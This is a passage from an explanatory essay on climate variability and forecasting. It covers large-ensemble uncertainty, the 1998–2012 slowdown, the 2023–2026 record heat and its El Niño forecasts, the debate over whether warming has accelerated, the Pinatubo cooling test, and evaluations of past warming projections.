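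They tested the formula against the 40-run ensemble. They took σ from the last 500 years of a separate simulation in which greenhouse gases stayed at 1990 levels, and calculated how much 50-year trends should differ by chance. The result agreed with the actual spread of the 40 runs over most of the world's land. In this model, then, chance affects a local 50-year trend about as much as it would if the winters were unrelated, with no sign of large hidden cycles. An unforced simulation also shows how much the climate varies on its own, which the temperature records couldn't, though only for the model's climate.

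### Rain and wind

Relative to the noise, the forced signal is weaker for rain than for temperature. Deser and colleagues divided the forced 50-year trend at each place by the standard deviation of the trends across the runs. When this signal-to-noise ratio is 2, about 98% of runs have a trend in the same direction as the forced one, compared with 84% when it is 1 and 69% when it is 0.5.

The ratio for summer temperature was 4–5 over the western and eastern United States. For winter temperature in the middle of the continent, it was 1–2 in the American model and 3–4 in the German one. For rain and snow, it was generally below 1 over the contiguous United States in both models and both seasons. It was also mostly below 1 for air pressure at sea level, which governs the winds. The winds are therefore a large source of chance variation in temperature trends, but show little forced change themselves.

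In the 40 runs, the change in winter precipitation by 2060 ranged from −23% to +17% over the southern half of North America. Over the northern part, precipitation rose in every run, by 9–18%, and over all the world's land it rose by 6–8%. Some rainfall forecasts are therefore firm, but Deser, Knutti and colleagues doubt that models will ever predict local rainfall precisely enough for Seattle to decide how wide to make its storm drains.

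If a town's winter rainfall varies by 20% from year to year, the years-to-detection formula gives about 78 years for a forced trend of 2% per decade to exceed twice its standard error, and about 124 years for a trend of 1% per decade.

### Chance, models and emissions

Chance is only one reason that projections differ. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the uncertainty in ten-year average temperatures into three parts, using 15 models and three paths of emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated the curve as the forced change. They measured internal variability from the scatter around the curves, model uncertainty from the differences between models' curves, and scenario uncertainty from the differences between the averages for each emissions path.

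They added these parts as variances. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and model differences contribute 0.4 °C, the total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5 °C. Chance then accounts for 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the variance.

For the first decade ahead, internal variability made up 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model differences were the largest part almost everywhere, and by the ninth, emissions were the largest part over much of the globe. Relative to the expected warming, the uncertainty was smallest a few decades ahead, because chance has more effect on nearer forecasts and unknown emissions add more uncertainty to later ones. The lead time with the smallest relative uncertainty was about 30 years for some regions and 80 for others.

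Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the division with newer models, and Hawkins was among them. These are the shares for the most recent generation of models (CMIP6), averaged over the map. Internal variability is what remains after the other two:

| Decade | Internal variability | Model differences | Emissions |
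|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The shares depend on the models as well as on the climate. In the previous generation of models, differences between models contributed only 26% of the uncertainty in 2045–2054, and emissions 65%. The newer set includes models that warm more strongly, and its emissions paths diverge later. Internal variability contributes the smallest share in the tropics and the largest at high latitudes. For rain, it is the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and near Seattle it still causes over 70% of the uncertainty in winter rain at the end of the century.

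Hawkins and Sutton concluded that research could reduce much of the uncertainty for the next few decades, because better models would agree more closely and starting forecasts from the observed ocean might improve them for about ten years. Deser and her co-authors replied that part of the apparent disagreement between models was chance, because a smooth curve fitted to one run also follows that run's slow, random drifts.

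Large ensembles made it possible to test this. Lehner and colleagues treated the runs of a single model as if each came from a different model, so a perfect method would show no differences between models. The curve-fitting method produced false differences that made up about 10% of the uncertainty in global temperature around 2020, falling below 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, they peaked at 10% to 50%, depending on which model supplied the runs. The original division therefore holds up well for the globe but understates the uncertainty due to chance in small regions, which better models can't remove.

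### More runs, and runs that vary by the wrong amount

Large ensembles take a lot of computing time, so several groups now train AI models to imitate a climate model and produce extra runs faster. Clyne, Couairon and colleagues (2025) trained one, *ArchesClimate*, on a French model's simulations of past decades, and for several variables its runs could stand in for the original's. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, 2026) describes an emulator of a linked atmosphere and ocean that runs about 40 times faster than the original. It uses random numbers to create natural fluctuations and reproduces El Niño closely, but it does less well on the rarest extremes of rainfall. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) raises the concern that the runs in some AI ensembles differ too little from one another, and that emulators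 could likewise understate internal variability.

Large ensembles can also be used to test methods for estimating the forced change from the real world's single history. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) applies several such methods to each run of several ensembles, as if that run were the only record. It then compares each estimate with the average of all the runs, which it treats as the correct answer.

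More runs don't help if a model has the wrong amount of internal variability. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) calls the spread of its detailed regional ensemble "pseudo-aleatoric" because the randomness is the model's rather than nature's. In the seven ensembles that Lehner and colleagues compared, internal variability accounted for 40% to 80% of the uncertainty in Sahel summer rainfall in the first half of the century, depending on the model, so at least some of those models must be wrong.

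The 40-run model varies 15–25% too much in parts of North America. This error changes the years-to-detection figure by a smaller percentage, because the years grow only as the two-thirds power of σ. If the true σ at the example place were 0.8 °C instead of 1 °C, detecting its trend would take 32 years instead of 38.

Thompson and colleagues recommend taking σ from observations instead, and found that the model's value differed significantly from the observed one over much of western North America, southern Asia and the tropics. McKinnon and Deser (2018) go further and use the observed record to build a statistical model that generates alternative histories. Short records limit both approaches. The observations that Thompson and colleagues used cover 1979–2013, too short a period to reveal a 60-year swing.

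Too little variability in the models would matter most where the real climate has done something the models almost never simulate. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews such cases, along with trends that models do reproduce, including the warming of the globe and the Arctic and the weakening of the summer jet stream over Eurasia. Models fail to reproduce the strengthening of the winter jet over the North Atlantic since 1951. In most models, the eastern tropical Pacific warms more than the west, but between 1979 and 2023 the west warmed more. Only 1 of 495 runs had a trend as large as the central observed estimate, and 20 had one larger than the lowest estimate.

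One run in 495 corresponds to about 2.9 standard deviations on a bell curve. If the real Pacific varies 50% more than the models' Pacific, the same trend is only 1.9 standard deviations from the average, and about 3% of runs should match it. That would still be unusual, so the models may also have the forced response wrong. Simpson and colleagues list other possible causes, including errors in the observations and in the forcing that modellers supply. They also warn that anyone who compares enough regions, variables and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

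## Short runs of years: the 1998–2012 slowdown and the heat of 2023–2026

The tropical Pacific is also the largest natural source of year-to-year swings in global temperature. Conditions there persist from one season to the next, which allows some forecasts but makes ten or fifteen years of data a poor guide to the climate's underlying probabilities.

### El Niño and its memory

In ordinary years the trade winds push warm surface water westwards along the equator, and cold water rises in the east to replace it. During an El Niño, which happens every two to seven years, the winds weaken, less cold water rises, and the warm water spreads back east and heats the air above it. A strong El Niño raises the global average temperature by about 0.2 °C, according to 虎嗅网's *2026年或成史上最热年份，超强厄尔尼诺推高全球气温* (2026), a Chinese news article. That is about as much as greenhouse gases warmed the Earth in a decade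 of the late twentieth century. La Niña, the opposite phase, temporarily lowers the global average.

Heat builds up below the surface of the Pacific before it reaches the top. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, therefore track heat in the upper 300 m of the equatorial Pacific, which gives an earlier sign of an El Niño than the surface temperature does. Once the surface warms, the winds weaken further and let more warm water move east, which can keep the event going for months. Global temperature lags the Pacific by about three months, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) in *The first month above 2C*, so the state of the Pacific in November helps predict global temperature in February.

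The El Niño of 2026 shows how long this memory lasts. In mid-December 2025 the Pacific was still in a La Niña, and the official American outlook forecast only a return to neutral conditions, with a 68% chance by early spring. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025), in *Global Temperature in 2025, 2026, 2027*, pointed out that many models already predicted an El Niño starting in the second half of 2026. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, declared one on 11 June, which rasmus (2026), in *This new El Niño is different*, calls unusually early in the year.

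The size of the event was harder to foresee. In December Hansen and colleagues assumed only that it would be at least moderate. As late as May, NOAA gave a 37% chance that the central Pacific would be 2 °C or more above normal by the end of the year, the usual mark of a very strong El Niño. By July about 91% of forecast runs exceeded the 2015–16 record, according to a post by Hausfather that (Roughly) Daily (2026) quotes. Part of the change came from bursts of westerly wind in the spring, which Hansen and colleagues link to tropical cyclones. Those storms, which nobody could have forecast in December, are a large example of Hasselmann's random kicks to the slow ocean.

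### The slowdown of 1998–2012

Between 1998 and 2012 the Earth's surface seemed to warm very little, and critics of climate science said that global warming had stopped. The IPCC's 2013 report found a trend of 0.04 °C per decade over those 15 years in the British temperature record, compared with an average of 0.21 °C per decade in the climate models. Of 114 model runs, 111 showed faster warming than the record did.

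The choice of starting year accounts for some of this. One of the strongest El Niños on record made 1998 exceptionally hot. In a 15-year trend, the first year is seven years from the middle, and the squared distances of all 15 years from the middle add up to 280. Making the first year 0.2 °C warmer therefore lowers the trend by 0.2 × 7/280 = 0.005 °C per year, or 0.05 °C per decade, about a quarter of the warming in the models. The IPCC found trends of 0.13 and 0.14 °C per decade for the 15-year periods starting in 1995 and 1996. It also found that in the 15 years ending in 1998, the real world warmed faster than 93 of the 114 runs.

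Researchers offered three kinds of explanation for the rest:

- **The Pacific.** La Niña conditions were common after 1998. Kosaka and Xie (2013), in *Recent global-warming hiatus tied to equatorial Pacific surface cooling*, ran a climate model with the usual forcing but made its sea surface follow the observed temperatures in the central and eastern tropical Pacific, about 8% of the Earth's surface. The simulated global temperature then slowed down much as the real one had.
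- **The forcing.** Modellers had to supply their runs with volcanoes and sunlight for years that hadn't happened yet. The Sun then entered the weak part of its 11-year cycle, and several smaller eruptions added haze. The IPCC attributed the slowdown in roughly equal parts to weaker forcing and to internal variability, with medium confidence.
- **The data.** The British record had few readings from the Arctic, which was warming fastest. When Cowtan and Way (2014) filled the gaps with the help of satellites, the trend since 1997 became two and a half times as large. Karl and colleagues (2015) corrected for the replacement of ships by buoys, which give slightly cooler readings of the same water, and the 1998–2012 trend in NOAA's record rose from 0.04 to 0.09 °C per decade.

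The explanations overlap and could together account for more than the whole gap, so nobody can assign exact shares. The Pacific experiment is the most direct. It shows that the Pacific's cooling was enough to slow global warming for a decade, but it takes that cooling as given and so doesn't explain it.

A second dispute was over whether the slowdown needed explaining at all. With yearly scatter of 0.1 °C, and half of each year's anomaly carrying over into the next, the chance error in a 15-year global trend is about 0.10 °C per decade. The gap between 0.21 and 0.04 °C per decade is 1.7 times that, which chance would produce in about one 15-year period in twenty. People also noticed this period because it looked flat, and the flattest stretch of a long record will usually look unlikely.

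Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017) formalised that objection. Hausfather (2026) recalls in *How not to detect warming acceleration* that they warned against testing many possible start dates and reporting only the best one, and against fitting a separate line to the recent years that needn't join up with the earlier trend. Fyfe and colleagues (2016) argued in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the slowdown was real and worth studying. Much of the disagreement was about which question to ask. One question was whether the long-term trend had changed, and the data gave no good reason to think it had. The other was why nearly every model run was warmer than the Earth over those years. That mismatch had physical causes, and finding them exposed gaps in the temperature record and errors in the assumed forcing.

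The slowdown did not last, and 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new global temperature record. Hausfather has since fitted a line to the years from 1970 to 2025, allowing its slope to change once, at whichever year best fits the data. The slope changes in 2012, rising from 0.18 to 0.35 °C per decade. Extending the slowdown's trend from 2012 would have given a forecast of about 0.05 °C of warming by 2025, and using the models' average would have given 0.27 °C. The fitted line rose by 0.46 °C over that period.

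### The surprise of 2023

September 2023 beat the previous September record by an "enormous margin", according to the *September 2023 Temperature Update* (2023) from Berkeley Earth, a research group that compiles one of the main global temperature records. An El Niño had begun that year, but its heat normally arrives after the Pacific warming has peaked, and the 2023 records fell well before the peak. The warmth also lasted. In the ERA5 reconstruction, 2024 was 1.60 °C above the 1850–1900 average and 2025, a year without an El Niño, was 1.47 °C above it, according to ECMWF's *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show*.

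Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2024), in *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo*, estimated that greenhouse warming, the developing El Niño and other known influences left about 0.2 °C of 2023's heat unexplained. They traced most of it to a drop in the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, mainly because low cloud decreased over the northern middle latitudes and the tropics. The cloud might have decreased by chance, in response to warming itself, or because the air contained fewer sulphate particles, on which cloud droplets form.

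A 2020 rule made the air cleaner by cutting the sulphur in ship fuel. Hansen and colleagues think that cleaner shipping has added at least a few tenths of a watt per square metre to the forcing over the past decade, while Forster and Hausfather estimate 0.079. In the energy equation, with *λ* at 1.3, a forcing of 0.079 eventually warms the Earth by 0.06 °C and one of 0.3 by 0.23 °C. With the 50-metre ocean, less than half of that warming would have arrived by 2023. So even the larger forcing would account for only about 0.1 °C of the missing 0.2 °C, although a higher climate sensitivity would raise that contribution somewhat.

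In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) lists the fuel rule among the ways real forcing has departed from the scenarios modellers wrote more than 15 years ago. Others include the fall in Chinese air pollution and the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga, an underwater volcano that sent a lot of water vapour into the upper atmosphere.

Internal variability may have contributed more to the 2023 warmth than these suggest. Raghuraman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 global warming spike was driven by the El Niño–Southern Oscillation*, searched long climate simulations for jumps as large as the one from 2022 to 2023. Such jumps occurred in fewer than 2% of years, but in about 10% of cases where an El Niño followed a long La Niña, as it did in 2023. That is common enough that the jump needs no special cause, though the estimate relies on the models having the right amount of variability.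 Hausfather still calls the 2023 warmth hard to explain fully, three years after it occurred.

### Forecasting 2026 as it happened

Hausfather forecasts each year's global temperature as a distribution. He fits a model to the years since 1950 without major volcanic eruptions, predicting annual temperature from the long-term trend, the previous year's anomaly, the months already observed and the state of the Pacific. He then draws 10,000 possible outcomes that reflect the uncertainty of the fit and the spread of about 650 El Niño forecast runs. The share of outcomes above the 2024 record is his estimate of the chance of a new record.

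Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), a repost of his account, describes how the forecast changed. In December 2025 his central estimate for 2026 was 1.41 °C above 1850–1900, with a range of 1.27 to 1.55 °C. By 30 July it was 1.50 °C, with a 32% chance of a record. To see why, he recalculated the odds for earlier months using only the information available at the time and one El Niño model fewer. In this recalculation, the chance rose from about 7% in March to 35% in July, and new El Niño forecasts accounted for about 84% of the rise. The weather contributed little, and the year's average to date fell from 1.41 °C in January–March to 1.39 °C in January–June.

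The chance of beating the 2024 record had reached 67% by 3 November, when Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, put the year at about 1.52 °C. His central estimate had risen by only 0.02 °C since July, but that moved it from just below the record to just above it, which was enough to double the chance.

Berkeley Earth's published odds of a record did not use an El Niño forecast. Its *September 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) lists a 16% chance after February, 5% after March and about 2.5% after May. Two months later a record was more likely than not. Hausfather attributes most of the difference between these odds and his own to his use of forecasts of the Pacific. Such forecasts matter little in most years but a great deal when a strong El Niño is forming, as in 1997, 2015 and 2023.

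Hansen had at first expected 2027 to set a new record, at about 1.7 °C above the 1880–1920 average. On 30 April he and his colleagues predicted that 2026 would also be warmer than 2024. They argued that 2026 should be compared with 2023, the last year in which an El Niño began. The sea surface was at least 0.1 °C warmer than in 2023, and they expected that difference to last. They also predicted that monthly temperatures would overtake those of 2024 in midyear. This was about right, since each month through June was cooler than the same month in 2024 and each month from August was warmer.

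The two forecasts were less opposed than they sounded, because Hansen's was about NASA's record and Hausfather's about the average of six. Hausfather's model gave these chances that 2026 would beat 2024 in each record:

| Record | Late July | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth | 66% | 97% |
| NASA | 65% | likely |
| HadCRUT5 (Britain) | 35% | too close to call |
| NOAA | 24% | too close to call |
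| ERA5 (Europe) | 13% | under 20% |
| JRA-3Q (Japan) | 9% | too close to call |

The records agree closely on how warm 2026 is but differ on 2024. ERA5 and JRA-3Q show 2024 as especially hot, so it is harder to beat in those two records.

A record would not show that the 7% was a mistake, since things with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. Testing whether the odds are reliable would take a long run of such forecasts, to see whether records follow about a third of those that give a one-in-three chance. If 2027 does not set a record, that would be stronger evidence of a mistake, because in early November Hausfather put the chance at 96%. His central estimate was about 1.7 °C, the figure Hansen had given in December 2025, when Hausfather's was 1.57 °C.

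### The first month above 2 °C

November 2026 averaged 2.05 °C above 1850–1900 in ERA5. Hausfather reported on 2 December that it was the first of the dataset's 1,043 months to reach 2 °C, and that it beat the previous record, set in December 2023, by 0.27 °C. Fifteen days in November passed 2 °C, compared with five in all the years before. Gloninger (2026), in *The Month the Planet Crossed 2°C*, gave the same monthly figure and noted that the data are preliminary. Other groups have not yet published their November figures, and some may be just under 2 °C, since datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C.

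Hausfather splits November's figure into a long-term trend, now at 1.48 °C, and a spike of 0.59 °C above it, after rounding. The warmest months of earlier big El Niños were 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the trend at the time. The trend has risen by 0.34 °C since early 2016, so a spike the size of the one in February 2016 would bring a month to about 1.9 °C today. The rest of November's warmth came from the stronger El Niño.

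The hottest month in absolute terms was August 2026, at 16.96 °C, which was 0.01 °C warmer than July 2023, according to C3S's *August 2026 was the warmest month ever recorded globally* (2026). The Earth as a whole is always warmest in the northern summer, so a November can be much further above normal without being as hot.

The Paris Agreement's limits refer to long-term warming, which the IPCC measures with a 20-year average. That average is now estimated at about 1.4 to 1.5 °C, because the 20 years centred on 2026 run into the 2030s and cannot yet be fully measured. A single month can pass a threshold years before the average does. The first month above 1 °C was March 1990, and the average reached 1 °C in 2011. The first month above 1.5 °C was January 2016, and Hausfather expects the average to reach that level between 2026 and 2029 if recent trends continue. By the same extrapolation,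 it would reach 2 °C between 2043 and 2047, unless changes in emissions alter the trend.

AP's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026) reported that November was as warm as many climate models had projected for seven or eight years later. Some of that gap is expected, because long climate projections don't start from the present state of the Pacific. Their El Niños fall in different years and largely cancel in an average of many runs, so a month near the peak of a record El Niño should be well above that average.

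### Has warming accelerated?

Most researchers in this dispute think the Earth is warming faster than it was. They disagree about whether the temperature record alone can prove it, how large the change is and what caused it. The physical argument for faster warming is that greenhouse gas emissions remain near their peak while air pollution, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight, has fallen substantially over two decades.

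Beaulieu and colleagues (2024) tested for a change in the warming trend without assuming when it occurred, and detected none in data up to 2023. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) added a year and got the same result from the raw data. After subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun, they found an acceleration with 98% confidence. Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026) gives their rates as about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015 and about 0.2 °C before.

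Lenssen considers their methods generally sound, but objects that the tests treat the subtraction of natural variation as exact. Some of that variation remains in the adjusted series, and accounting for it would widen the error bars. He also compared trends in climate models, keeping those whose warming rates the evidence supports. On average, these models warmed by 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 and 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025. Warming in the models therefore speeds up at about the right time, but individual runs vary so much that the trends for the two periods overlap.

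Jin and Pu (2026) went further and reported a statistically significant doubling of the warming rate, from 0.20 °C per decade over 1971–2025 to 0.40 °C over 2011–2025. Hausfather agrees that warming has sped up but thinks they made both of the mistakes that Rahmstorf and colleagues had found in claims of a slowdown. First, the trend line for the recent years starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes it steeper. A continuous line that bends in 2010 rises at 0.32 °C per decade after the bend. Second, Jin and Pu tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and kept the one with the greatest contrast, without adjusting their test for that search.

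To measure the effect, Hausfather made 5,000 artificial records that warm at a steady 0.20 °C per decade, with the same year-to-year scatter and carryover as the real record. The procedure found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them, though a sound test should do so in at most 5%. He also ran the more demanding test on raw data up to 2025 and found a probability of 0.06 that steady warming would produce so large a change, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When he included El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun in the same calculation, the probability fell below 0.001.

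Over the 15 years of the slowdown, warming fell 0.17 °C per decade short of the models' average, and over the 13 years since 2012 it has exceeded the earlier trend by the same amount. Anyone who dismissed the slowdown as too short to mean much should be equally wary of the raw trend since 2012. However, removing the effect of El Niño makes the slowdown disappear and the acceleration clearer. Foster and Rahmstorf made this adjustment in 2011 and found steady warming through 2010. Changes in forcing are also consistent with an acceleration.

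According to Sinclair (2026) in *Big if True*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler said in March 2026 that a definitive statement might need 30 years of data. That is a reasonable standard for the raw record, but forecasting requires less, since a forecaster can give a change in the warming rate a high probability without proving it. Foster, commenting under Lenssen's article, wrote that estimates of the current rate run from 0.24 to 0.30 °C per decade and that nobody he knows still believes it is slightly less than 0.2.

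### Why the hot years can't settle it

Hansen attributes the acceleration to a climate more sensitive than the IPCC's best estimate, one that would warm by 4 to 5 °C rather than 3 °C if carbon dioxide doubled. He thinks that growing pollution hid part of the greenhouse warming between 1970 and 2005, and that the forcing has grown at least twice as fast since then because the air is cleaner. Hausfather's estimate of the sensitivity is nearer 3.5 °C. In July, Hansen (2026) warned against attributing a record to El Niño, because 2024 was a peak El Niño year and 2026 is only the year before a peak.

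Yet Hausfather's statistical model, which contains no assumption about sensitivity or pollution, also produced 1.7 °C for 2027, so that result can't favour either account. Warming at 0.34 °C per decade from 2012 would add only 0.14 °C more by 2026 than warming at 0.24 °C per decade. A strong El Niño adds about 0.2 °C, and this one is stronger than any in the record, so nobody knows its contribution precisely enough to isolate the rest of the warming.

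Hot years at the end of a record raise its trend, just as the hot year of 1998 lowered the trend for 1998–2012. If the last two years of a 15-year period are each 0.2 °C too warm, the trend rises by about 0.09 °C per decade. Trends that end in 2027 will therefore look steep whether or not the underlying rate has changed again.

The cool years between El Niños are a better test. Early in 2026, Hansen argued in *Another El Nino Already?* that the low point after the 2023–24 event, about 1.4 °C, would be higher than any El Niño peak of the previous decade, and took this as strong support for acceleration. If an El Niño year is 0.2 °C above the trend and a La Niña year 0.1 °C below it, a low can exceed a peak from ten years earlier only if the trend has risen by more than 0.3 °C. The argument is fair, but the latest La Niña was weak and probably lowered temperatures by less than 0.1 °C, so the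 trend need not have risen quite so much.

Satellite measurements provide evidence that depends less on surface temperature. The Earth took in about 0.5 watts per square metre more than it gave out in the 2000s, and about 1.25 more over the past decade. In the energy equation this surplus is *F* − *λT*, which shrinks as the Earth warms unless the forcing keeps growing. The Earth warmed by roughly 0.4 °C between the middles of the two periods. To produce the larger surplus despite that warming, the forcing must have grown by about 1.3 watts per square metre if *λ* is 1.3, or by about 1.1 if *λ* is about 0.87, the value implied by Hansen's sensitivity of 4.5 °C. Greenhouse gases supplied about 0.7 watts per square metre of that growth at Hansen's rate of 0.45 per decade.

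By this rough calculation, something else added 0.4 to 0.6 watts. Cleaner air is the obvious candidate, though a natural change in clouds could have contributed. The surplus is therefore better evidence of faster warming than any single hot year. It is less useful for determining the sensitivity, because the two values of *λ* require forcings that differ by less than the uncertainty in pollution's effect on clouds. Hausfather expects the energy measurements and the years after this El Niño to settle the matter.

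## Past predictions checked against what happened

Hansen and Hausfather will not have their answer for some years, but many older climate forecasts can already be checked. The most familiar is that next July will be warmer than next January in the Northern Hemisphere.

### The seasons

At 45° north, about the latitude of Minneapolis, the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages about 480 watts per square metre in late June and 120 in late December. The difference is roughly 90 times the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Forecasting that July will be warmer than January takes no knowledge of today's weather, so it is a prediction of Lorenz's second kind. Its success shows that the statistics of a chaotic system can be forecast in at least some cases.

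A correct forecast of the seasons is weak evidence about greenhouse warming, because forecasters can make one from past records alone. Climate models do calculate the seasons from sunlight. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) describes a study by Koutsoyiannis and colleagues in which six models captured the seasonal variation in records from eight places. But modellers adjust their models mainly to match the present-day climate, which includes the seasons. Predicting a change that nobody had used to adjust the models would be a harder test.

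### Mount Pinatubo

After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, Hansen's group at NASA ran its climate model with a volcanic haze nearly twice as thick as the one El Chichón, a Mexican volcano, had produced in 1982. Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, forecast a "dramatic but temporary break" in the recent warming. They still expected 1991 to rank among the warmest years, because the eruption had come too late in the year to prevent it. The predicted cooling was about half a degree, according to *Science*'s news report *Pinatubo global cooling on target*. Discover (1994) reported that the group also predicted a slow recovery in 1993 and a full return of greenhouse warming by the mid-1990s.

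Hansen made the forecast before anyone knew the outcome. In June 1992 he told The Christian Science Monitor that the eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate (*'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*).

Parker, Wilson and colleagues, in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, found that the eruption lowered the average global surface temperature by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey volume on the eruption, puts the cooling at up to about 0.4 °C over large parts of the Earth. *Discover* reported that the planet was coolest late in 1992 and recovered gradually in 1993. Summers were cool in continental interiors, as the model had forecast, particularly in the American Midwest. The global average typically varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year, so chance is a poor explanation for a drop four or five times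 as large.

The forecast was less accurate for winters. Parts of the northern continents were warmer in the winters of 1991–92 and 1992–93 than the model had simulated, which Parker and colleagues attribute to changes in the winds.

Nobody could have made this forecast in May 1991, because nobody knew the volcano would erupt. The model calculated the effect of a given haze, so the forecast held only if the haze was about as thick as the group had assumed.

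### What the eruption revealed about water vapour

Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Warming should therefore add vapour, which causes more warming. In climate models this feedback roughly doubles the warming that greenhouse gases produce, but for more than a decade critics questioned whether the models represented it correctly.

The water vapour feedback should also amplify cooling, which Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002) tested in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*. They ran a climate model three times with the eruption's haze and three times without it, each time for five years from January 1991. In the runs with the haze, the lower atmosphere cooled by about as much as satellites had measured, with a peak of roughly 0.5 °C some 18 months after the eruption. Total water vapour fell by about 3% in both the model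 and the satellite data.

They then repeated the experiment with the feedback disabled, so that changes in water vapour no longer affected how much heat the model's atmosphere trapped. These are the average coolings between June 1991 and December 1995:

| | Average cooling (°C) |
|---|---|
| Satellite measurements | 0.30 |
| Model with water-vapour feedback | 0.31 |
| Model without it | 0.19 |

Removing the estimated effect of El Niño changes the measured figure to 0.33, give or take 0.03, which is still far above 0.19.

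The evidence was weakest for the upper atmosphere, where water vapour is scarce and hard to measure but strongly affects how much heat the Earth loses. Soden and colleagues avoided this difficulty by calculating the infrared radiation that a satellite would have detected above their simulated atmosphere. If the upper air had not dried out, the temperature inferred from that radiation would have fallen by about 0.8 °C, more than twice the drop that satellites recorded.

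The model's clouds were fixed in advance, so the experiment can't rule out that clouds caused some of the real amplification. Soden and colleagues accept that another process could in principle have caused it instead of water vapour, but point out that the air dried as the model predicted.

The eruption is much less useful for determining how far doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, because the haze disappeared before the full response could develop. In the energy equation with the 50-metre ocean, a haze whose forcing starts at 4 watts per square metre and fades by 63% a year produces a peak cooling of 0.41 °C if *λ* is 1.3 and 0.45 °C if *λ* is 0.87. Those values of *λ* correspond to 3 °C and 4.5 °C of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, but the 0.04 °C difference in cooling is smaller than the ordinary scatter between years. Hansen, Sato and colleagues later noted in *A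 Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* that the cooling after the largest eruptions of the past century was perhaps less than simple energy calculations would suggest.

### Half a century of warming projections

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published an influential early estimate of greenhouse warming in 1967. They modeled a single column of air with fixed relative humidity and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by about 2 °C. They didn't estimate when this warming would happen, so nobody could check the result directly against thermometer readings. A dated forecast also needs a projection of carbon dioxide levels, and Manabe supplied one in 1970 that ran to 2000.

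*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested Manabe's projection and 16 others, the latest from the IPCC's 2001 report. It compared each one with measured temperatures from the year the projection was published to 2017, or to the year the projection ended if that was sooner. The main analysis left out the IPCC's 2007 projection because ten years was too short a test.

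Two tests compared each projection with observations. One compared the rate of warming over time. The other compared the warming per unit of forcing, calculated by dividing the warming by the growth in human-caused forcing and multiplying by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing used for doubled carbon dioxide. For example, warming of 0.5 °C with forcing growth of 1 watt per square metre gives 1.85 °C. A projection passed if the 95% range for the difference between it and the observations included zero.

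Ten of the 17 past projections were consistent with the observed warming over time. Four showed too much warming and three showed too little. Fourteen were consistent with the observed warming per unit of forcing.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and a forecast of no warming scores 0. A projection that warms 50% too fast gets about 0.5, and one that warms twice as fast as the Earth gets about 0. These are some of the median scores:

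| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The average over all 17 is 0.69 on both tests, so a typical projection was wrong by about 30% of the warming that occurred.

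The early projections are the most impressive, because scientists in the 1970s thought that the world had been cooling for several decades. They had no warming trend to extrapolate, and nobody could have adjusted a model to match warming that hadn't happened yet. Some of the projections were accurate partly by luck, though. Several models from the 1970s, including Manabe's, assumed that the air adjusts to a forcing at once, ignoring the delay caused by the ocean, so they warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small, and the two errors roughly cancelled. According to a summary of the evaluation on RealClimate, today's models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons", but that description is too generous for some of the 1970s models.

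The 17 results are also not independent evidence, because the projections overlap in time, three come from one model, and all are tested against the same observed climate. Short projections pass more easily because their uncertainty is larger. The IPCC's 2001 projection scored 0.81 on warming over time, but the range for that score is 0.15 to 0.98.

### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

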